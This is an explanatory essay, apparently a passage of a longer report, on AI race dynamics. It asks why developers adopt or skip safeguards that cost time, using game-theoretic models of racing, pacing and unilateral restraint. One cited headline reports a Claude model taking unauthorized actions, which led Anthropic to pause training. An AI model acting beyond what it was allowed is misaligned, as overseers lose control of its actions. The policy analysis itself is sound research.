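# Safety measures that slow AI development: why developers adopt or skip them under competition

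## Why a safeguard that costs time is hard to adopt

Companies that build artificial intelligence can lower the chance that their systems cause harm by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, guarding it against theft, monitoring what it does, or testing it at length before anyone uses it. Every such measure has drawbacks, and one whose main drawback is the time it takes is called a slowing safeguard. A company may skip a slowing safeguard even if it believes the safeguard works, because its rivals keep working while it waits.

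The choice is hardest for frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes two safeguards that slow its work, which Anthropic, one of these developers, announced in November 2026. First, for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to help build later ones. Second, it will delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. A third example of a safeguard that takes time, more familiar from other products, is a long round of tests between the end of training and release to customers.

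None of these removes the danger entirely. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. But a model that was unsafe on day one is just as unsafe on day 15 unless people have learned something about it in between. A safeguard that removes only part of the risk is imperfect, and that matters a good deal for whether a company will accept the delay.

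### Three kinds of cost

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The extra burden this work places on a developer is called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax means that the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one. Leike proposes measuring it by the extra computing power needed to bring the score back up. For example, if a developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. OpenAI trained a version of its language model GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions, and Leike roughly guessed that its development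 tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, his team could do it in three because it could reuse data and code.

In a race, the tax in time is the hardest to make up. A developer can often make up for the other two by buying more computing power or hiring more staff. Alignment training, as Leike describes it, is a sequence of steps (collecting example prompts and answers, several kinds of training, evaluation by people), each of which needs debugging before the next can go well, so doubling the staff won't halve the time. Spending more can't shorten a waiting period, because the waiting is the safeguard. A delay also reduces the developer's lead, meaning how far it is ahead of the next developer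 in capability or in months. A company three months ahead loses that lead if it spends three months on a safeguard its rival skips.

This reasoning applies where being first is an advantage. Leike was thinking mostly about the market for language models, where he worried at least as much about performance as about delay, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Some safeguards improve performance, though, which makes the tax negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers have a commercial reason to adopt a safeguard like that. A waiting period always takes time, and even a company with no rivals would lose revenue for each day it held back a model that customers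 would have paid for.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual advantages of being first. The first company can keep its methods secret or patent them, tie customers to its product, and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. But the paper also cites work arguing that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and see what the market wants. It leaves open how much being first matters in AI, and describes its own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. Speed is still valuable at every point if companies compete indefinitely to stay ahead rather than to reach a finish line.

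### The adoption decision as arithmetic

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine. No company is known to decide this way.

Suppose a developer wins the race with chance *p*, and its system, if it wins, fails disastrously with chance *q*. A safeguard removes a share *e* of that risk, but the delay lowers the chance of winning to *p′*. Suppose also that the developer values only winning safely, so that losing and winning with a disaster are both worth nothing to it. Without the safeguard its chance of winning safely is *p*(1 − *q*). With the safeguard, the risk that remains is *q*(1 − *e*), so the developer adopts when

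*p′*(1 − *q*(1 − *e*)) > *p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning without the safeguard (*p*) and a 10% risk that its win is unsafe (*q*). It then wins safely 45% of the time. A perfect safeguard (*e* = 1) is worth adopting as long as the chance of winning stays above 45%, a drop of five percentage points. A safeguard that removes half the risk (*e* = 0.5) is worth adopting only down to about 47.4%, a drop of about 2.6 points, since 0.474 × 0.95 is about 0.45. If each month of delay lowered the chance of winning by one point, the developer would accept up to five months of delay for the perfect safeguard and roughly two and a half for the imperfect one.

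So imperfection roughly halves the slowdown a developer will accept. For small risks the rule is simple: the largest proportional loss in the chance of winning that the developer will tolerate is about *q* times *e*, the size of the risk times the share removed. (At high risks the rule loosens. With *q* at 50%, the developer would give up 25 points for the perfect safeguard and nearly 17 for the half-effective one.)

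The rule also depends heavily on the developer's own estimate of the danger. If the developer believes that *q* is 2% rather than 10%, even a perfect safeguard is worth only one point. Nobody can currently measure *q* or *e* with any precision, and Askell and colleagues warn that overconfident companies may unintentionally underinvest in safety. The calculation also leaves out the rival's response, which formal models of the race include. Finally, a developer may lose more or less ground than the length of a delay suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates very different effects for Anthropic's two delays.

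### Why the public would accept more delay

The developer in this example counts a disaster as a lost prize. For everyone else it is a disaster, whichever company causes it.

If the numbers stay the same and the rival is equally risky, the overall chance of disaster is 10% whichever company wins, as long as neither uses the safeguard. If the first developer adopts the half-effective safeguard and its chance of winning falls to 40%, its chance of winning safely drops from 45% to 38%, so it would refuse the trade. But the overall chance of disaster would fall to 8%, because 40% of the time the risk would be 5%, and 60% of the time it would be 10%. Against an equally risky rival, the safeguard makes the public safer however much it delays the developer, provided the developer still has some chance of winning.

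If the rival is more reckless, the public also has a limit on how much delay is worth accepting. With a rival whose risk is 20%, the safeguard lowers the overall risk only while the careful developer keeps at least a one-in-three chance of winning. Below that, the harm from making the rival more likely to win outweighs the safeguard's benefit. This limit still allows far more delay than the developer would choose for itself.

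Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality, and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen cars recalled in 2018 for a possible brake fault. Brake failure could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. They expect the problem to be worse for AI. A major failure could affect a large part of society that has no dealings with the developer. The damage could also exceed what the company or its insurer could pay. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, it has little financial reason to treat an even larger disaster as worse than one that would already bankrupt it. Some of the harm might also fall on future generations, who can't sue.

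Customers, courts and regulators give developers reasons to adopt safeguards despite the delay. These pressures are probably why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't compete by dropping their safety tests; Askell and colleagues think that established industries bear more of the consequences of their own failures. They judged these pressures weaker for AI, partly because buyers cannot tell how safe a model is. They also stress that they assume companies seek only profit as a deliberate worst case, since the people who run them care about other things. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is less inclined to rely on those other motives. He wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. He expects many problems with this, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their work on the public's behalf.

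### The prisoner's dilemma

A developer practises unilateral restraint when it slows down with no assurance that its rivals will too. The standard description of its predicament is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by acting in its own interest, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The earlier numbers produce a prisoner's dilemma. Two developers are equally likely to win, each system has a 10% risk, and each developer can adopt the safeguard that halves this risk. If both adopt it or both skip it, their chances of winning stay equal. If only one adopts it, that developer's chance of winning falls to 40% and the other's rises to 60%. The table gives each side's chance of winning safely, with the developer's first and its rival's second.

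| | Rival adopts | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer adopts | 47.5%, 47.5% | 38%, 54% |
| Developer skips | 54%, 38% | 45%, 45% |

The developer does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts it, the developer gets 54% by skipping and 47.5% by adopting. If the rival skips it, those figures fall to 45% and 38%. The rival reasons the same way, so both skip and get 45%, when both could have had 47.5% by adopting. Neither gains an advantage over the other, and both build riskier systems. When companies repeatedly cut safety because the others do, the result is a race to the bottom.

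Trust alone doesn't solve this version of the problem, because a developer that felt certain its rival would adopt would still do better by skipping. The payoffs have to change. A fine that hurt any company that skipped as much as losing ten points would be enough to make adopting the better choice in both columns. Repeated dealings can also help, as Askell and colleagues point out, because a company that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. The game may then become a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate provided that the others do, and here trust and verification are what count. (They add that very rapid AI progress would push things back towards a single round, with no tomorrow in which to retaliate.)

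Much of what Anthropic has asked for in 2026 can be seen as an attempt to change the incentives that competition creates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He says coordinated pacing would give developers time for this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". So that others can check whether developers keep their promises, he proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

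Amodei recommends that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic, acting alone, adopted a 14-day wait. A Reuters report in The Straits Times connects the shorter wait to investors and the race. That is what we would expect from the dilemma, though Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, which might also explain why the period is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the dilemma's logic altogether and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. This is an objection to the payoffs in the table, which a developer that cared mainly about avoiding catastrophe would not base on its own chances of winning.

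Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks a race to the top can counteract it. In a race to the top, one developer's good practice pushes its rivals to match it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, which relies on a practice attracting recruits, customers or good press. A long delay would have to earn a lot of goodwill to be worthwhile for the developer. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

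### Where the idea came from

The idea that safety takes time is older than the term "alignment tax". Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that aligning an advanced AI means writing extra code, doing extra testing and giving up some of the fastest ways of doing things. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making the term popular. Christiano (2020), in the conference talk *Current work in AI alignment*, surveyed ways of reducing the tax. The EA Forum's entry on the term records his other approach, which is to get developers to accept the tax by persuading them one at a time or helping them coordinate. Leike's three-way split came later, by January 2023, when LessWrong's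 *Alignment Tax* linked to it. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes much the same distinctions, between whether a safe system can compete on date, on cost and on performance. It argues that the answer depends on the scenario. If AI changes the world slowly, developers have time for a method that takes longer to get right.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether real developers behave like the one in the arithmetic. Researchers have built formal models of the race, argued about whether a careful leader can wait without falling behind, and estimated how much delay particular safeguards cause. Others have had people play the race in experiments, or studied how competition affected safety in other industries. The evidence also includes the companies' written promises, with their exceptions, and, since 2026, the record of developers that slowed down.

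## What formal models of the race predict

A developer considering a delay has to guess how its rivals will respond. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A modeller writes down what each developer can do and what it wants, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Researchers have built several such models of the AI race, but they disagree about whether openness makes the race safer, and even about whether a greater danger of catastrophe slows it down. Most of this disagreement comes from assumptions that are easy to overlook.

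### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

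Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the team behind can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would be safe with probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI turns out safe, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

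*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken. The team behind could win by dropping its own safety level to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a safe success. Staying behind is just as good for that team, because the leader has a 40% chance of a safe success and the team values that outcome half as much as its own. It therefore has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the team behind would gain by overtaking. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. It would need a lead of 0.5 to be completely safe.

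In this model, a developer can trade some of its lead for safety. Doubling the lead doubles the safety it can get this way, and so does halving the enmity. Askell and colleagues cite a similar result for races with no finish line, in which the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

The formula also depends on how much capability each unit of safety offsets. Because the score is *c* − *s*, that amount is one unit. If it were half a unit, the same leader could sustain a safety level of 0.8, and if it were two units, only 0.2. Nobody has measured this ratio for real safeguards, and it surely varies widely among them.

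### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions, but when µ is low, a less capable team can easily win by skimping on them.

They then compare three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own capability, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. They thought the first setting was close to the truth in 2013, when teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

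The case without information is the easiest to solve. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so safety falls as the number of teams or the level of enmity rises.

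The chances of disaster in this table come from putting numbers into the paper's formulas.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but adding teams usually does, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that setting only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

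The paper is best known for claiming that risk rises "the more teams know about each others' capabilities". Throughout the table, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But in the last row, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. The paper notes this for cases where both µ and enmity are low. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* narrows the claim further. In its model, public information is more dangerous than private information only if the race is highly decisive, meaning roughly that even a small performance advantage settles who wins. In less decisive races, knowing where everyone stands improves the outcome. Knowing can be dangerous because two developers may find out that they are nearly level and start cutting corners.

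All the teams would gain from an agreement to be safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and calculates a team's expected payoff before it knows whether it will win. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, that payoff is three quarters of the winner's expected safety. In the third row of the table, where everyone's capability is public, the winner is safe 77% of the time, so each team's expected payoff is about 0.58. If both teams could bind themselves to total safety, each team's expected payoff would be 0.75.

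### When safe behaviour spreads

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help such an agreement hold: developers trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them cooperate, they lose a lot if none do, a developer that cooperates alone loses little, and one that cheats alone gains little.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma did badly on several of these. Each developer gained only 2.5 percentage points if both adopted the safeguard, but lost 7 by adopting alone and gained 6.5 by skipping alone. Askell and colleagues suggest four ways to make cooperation more likely: correct false beliefs about the race, do joint research, open development to more oversight, and reward companies that meet ethical and safety standards. Oversight would mostly increase trust, while rewards would change the payoffs.

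Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask which behaviour prevails when developers copy whatever works for others. Their race has many rounds, and in each one a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. Playing SAFE slightly reduces the developer's payoff. Playing UNSAFE avoids that reduction and moves the developer forward *v* times as fast. The faster developer earns a small benefit each round, the first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that tie split the winnings. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability *p*, and one that does so half the time faces half that risk. Unsafe play may also be detected in any round, in which case the developer loses that round's earnings.

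The simulated population has 100 players and three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move.

If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. When everyone is unsafe, developers reach the prize *v* times as fast but keep it only 1 − *p* of the time. So they would all be better off safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or

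*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But safe play spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

The 3 comes from comparing what safe and unsafe developers win in a population split evenly between them. A safe developer gets half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets half a prize against another unsafe one and a whole prize against a safe one, so its total is three times as large. The risk of losing everything has to be large enough to cancel both that advantage and the extra speed.

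If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to make developers act safely. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off acting safely, but unsafe play takes over. The thresholds are the same for the conditional strategy. It doesn't help in a short race because a developer that starts retaliating in the second round has already fallen behind.

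In a long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the distant prize, and the two safe strategies do much better. At a 60% risk they dominate long races, though unsafe play dominates short ones.

Han and colleagues also conclude that regulation would do harm below the lower threshold, where fast and risky development brings the largest benefits. But they measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, so a 30% chance of ruin counts as acceptable if the gains are large enough. They checked that the results hold when a setback hits every developer in the race, but the payoffs still leave out everyone outside it. Their simulated developers also do little except copy whichever developers are succeeding, and experiments could test whether people in such a race would behave the same way.

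### Racing towards a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that a developer may stay in the race even if it thinks the race will probably end badly. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed, which makes the industry faster and raises the chance of catastrophe, given that someone builds AGI.

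There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected value to them of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they still race. In an account of the research by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

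This may be why some chief executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions of dollars to develop AI faster. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that their calls for regulation may be self-interested, because a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

The critical number also matters for policies that limit computing power, the main resource. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but past the critical number it raises the risk. (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager have studied the related question of subsidising computing power.) Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. A government-backed project that put safety first could also help by offering a safer route to AGI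 and making private firms more cautious.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes something similar called a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The paper uses real options theory, which puts a value on being able to wait before investing. When the winner takes everything, waiting loses most of its value. The region grows as the potential loss from a catastrophe increases, because firms then expect to lose from more deployments but are no less eager to deploy.

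If this is right, warning developers about the danger won't slow them down. But that depends on how much a firm's own choices affect the danger. If a rival will deploy anyway, and the catastrophe would be equally bad for both, holding back does little to protect a firm. In other models, a firm's restraint does lower its risk, and greater danger makes it more cautious.

### Slowing down only if the rival does

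Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

In the model, two firms each advance their technology until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, but existing technology is harmless. If the risk is low, each firm keeps going whatever the other does. If the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop provided the other does, so the firms face a coordination problem.

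When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the two coordinate on stopping, though later than they could. They continue developing at least as far as a monopolist would, and stop at the latest when the risk from continuing matches the extra profit a firm could make if its rival stood still. For example, if another month of progress would add 3% to a firm's future profits while its rival stood still, the firm would continue at a 2% monthly risk of ruin and stop at 4%.

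The outcome is worse if the firms are slow to notice each other's decisions. With a long enough delay, they may race until disaster, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival finding out and following in time. If each firm thinks the other may well be a fanatic that never stops, disaster is certain, even when both are in fact perfectly rational. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can make the outcome worse for a while, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first, and so neither stops.

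*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, which is closer to pacing than to the extreme choice of stopping for good. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from zero to full speed, and either can resume after a pause. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or how well prepared institutions are, rises at a steady rate *g*, expressed as a fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a risk that stays the same or grows with the distance from the threshold, and that continues even during a pause.

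Three outcomes are possible in equilibrium, depending on how the danger compares with the rewards of speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits rise as its own technology advances, and β the rate at which they fall as its rival's technology advances, with α greater than β. The "effective hazard" summarises the danger and is roughly the average rate of disaster along the path of a full-speed race.

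- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

A firm that races advances faster by 1 − *g* than one that paces. If both firms race, each gains from its own progress and loses from the other's, so its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the danger is smaller than that, the two firms are jointly better off racing. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)α and only avoids the danger in return. Slowing alone therefore makes sense only when the danger exceeds this larger amount.

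In one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed, they would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger would be enough to sustain pacing. Faster safety research makes firms more willing to wait for it. But if the industry is already far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

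Fudenberg and Koh's model and the suicide region have opposite implications about danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader's speed sets the level of risk, so a leader that slows down gains time in which its own profits are safer. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Hidden progress

Companies often have more advanced models in the laboratory than the ones they sell. In an extension of the second model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a firm's progress only when the firm deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up then gains a lead equal to the lag times 1 − *g* before its rival can react. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress.

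Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low and survives any lag when the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the lag is short enough. Firms could therefore benefit from showing one another their internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh, like Amodei, suggest using embedded evaluators to do this.

Armstrong and colleagues found that openness makes the race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn where they stand once and then make a single choice, so finding a rival close behind can only be a reason to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, and a firm that expects its rival to spot any cheating and retaliate has a reason not to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits companies that release models every few months. It may not fit the last stage of a race, because *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic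 Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but makes it unstable at the final "breakout" stage.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Most of these models show which way a change pushes developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect.

The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab devotes half of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents them as a scenario.

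Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay also does some harm because the labs spend longer with each dangerous model. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the "value of a month", and a value of 1% means that the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

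A lab keeps slowing down until the value of a month falls to what the month costs it, which Gan calls its hurdle. A single rule that set the pace for all three labs, in their joint interest, would have a hurdle of 0.25% a month, because the only cost would be getting paid later. A racing lab has a hurdle of about 8.3%, made up of

- 0.25 points for getting paid later,
- 0.5 points because the lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, the rest falling on its two rivals,
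- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its odds of winning the commercial prize.

Gan then computes how the takeoff would go under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
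| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing creates more risk than a common rule, partly because labs compete for a prize and partly because they don't count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk. Removing it after labs have to count all of that danger closes only 39% of the gap, because the two causes multiply each other's effects. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

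The 7.5 points are also a residual, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The resulting contest isn't extreme, since a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. So if companies do race this fast despite this much danger, the calculation shows that late payment and disregard for others' losses are too weak to explain it, but not that companies race mainly for the prize.

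In this model, extra safety work still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if labs keep racing. If a regulator made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety audits, will not slow the race.

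In its ideal form, open source does as well as a common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan notes that real releases come late and omit some research, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

All these predictions depend on safety knowledge growing during the delay. If it didn't, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

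### When one developer slows alone

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. An announcement that the firm could quietly drop would not have this effect.

Gan finds a much weaker response. If one of the three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the other two cut their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three labs were bound to that pace. For small slowdowns in a three-lab race, rivals ease off if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. Gan assumed a ratio of exactly three to one.

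In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do next. In one example, the level of danger falls in a middle range where racing and pacing are both equilibria. If the leader expects its rival to race regardless, it gets 0.3396 (in units of its starting profit) by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races, though the difference is under 2%. If the firms were level and could count on each other to pace, each would get 0.40. The firms, the danger and the profits are the same in both cases, so nobody could predict the outcome by studying the technology alone.

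We cannot determine from these models which case real developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but no developer today can say how far above it the leading models are, or whether research is narrowing that distance. Gan's hurdles depend just as heavily on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a racing lab accepts a month's delay in return for a hazard reduction of 1.7 points instead of 8.3, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. Below about 12%, no contest, however strong, reproduces the assumed racing speed, because impatience and disregard for others' losses already push labs beyond it. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. Gan plausibly reasons that a full-speed takeoff must be more dangerous than those general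 estimates, but we cannot learn how much more dangerous from any model of the race.

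## Whether a careful developer in the lead makes slow safeguards viable

Amodei thinks a careful company in the lead can accept safeguards that slow it down, and that its competitors will come to adopt them too. Anthropic has followed this strategy since its founding. Critics, including several former Anthropic safety researchers, doubt nearly every step of this reasoning.

### How the argument runs

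A company that is six months ahead can spend two of those months on safety and still be in front, while a company level with its rivals would fall behind by doing the same. Armstrong and colleagues' formula *s* = Δ/*e* expresses this idea: the level of safety *s* that the leader can maintain rises with its lead Δ.

A leader that adopts a slow safeguard shows that it is workable. Until someone has tried a waiting period, for example, a company can plausibly object that having one would drive its customers away. That objection is harder to make once the market leader has adopted a waiting period and kept its customers. Amodei describes this as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible", and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

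Finally, rivals have to copy the safeguard. Amodei expects them to use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and to match its practices to compete for talented staff. He also thinks published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry, which could lead regulators to demand more. His best evidence is his recruiting tactic, which he says works "almost without fail" once a few candidates have told other companies why they chose Anthropic.

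The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic. The company they turned down then gets an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care. He thinks the effect is usually good anyway. A bigger problem for slow safeguards is that a rival can please recruits by publishing a policy or hiring a safety team, which requires far less sacrifice than matching a two-month delay.

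### Losing to a riskier rival

If nobody copies the safeguard, slowing down can increase the danger even when the safeguard works as intended. In the earlier example, where the rival changes nothing, a safeguard cut the careful developer's risk from 10% to 5% but also cut its chance of winning from 50% to 40%.

If the rival's risk is 20%, the total risk without the safeguard is 15%, halfway between the rival's 20% and the careful developer's 10%. With the safeguard, the careful developer contributes 2 points (40% of 5%) and the rival 12 (60% of 20%), so the total falls to 14%. If the rival's risk is 40%, the safeguard raises the total from 25% to 26%. The break-even point is a rival risk of 30%, where the total is 20% with or without the safeguard.

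In the symbols of the earlier example, with *r* for the rival's risk, the safeguard makes the public safer as long as

*p′qe* > (*p* − *p′*)(*r* − *q*).

The left side is the risk the safeguard removes in the cases where the careful developer still wins, here 2 points. The right side is the chance of winning that passes to the rival, multiplied by how much riskier the rival is. If the careful developer loses ten points of winning chance, the right side is 1 point against the 20% rival and 3 points against the 40% rival.

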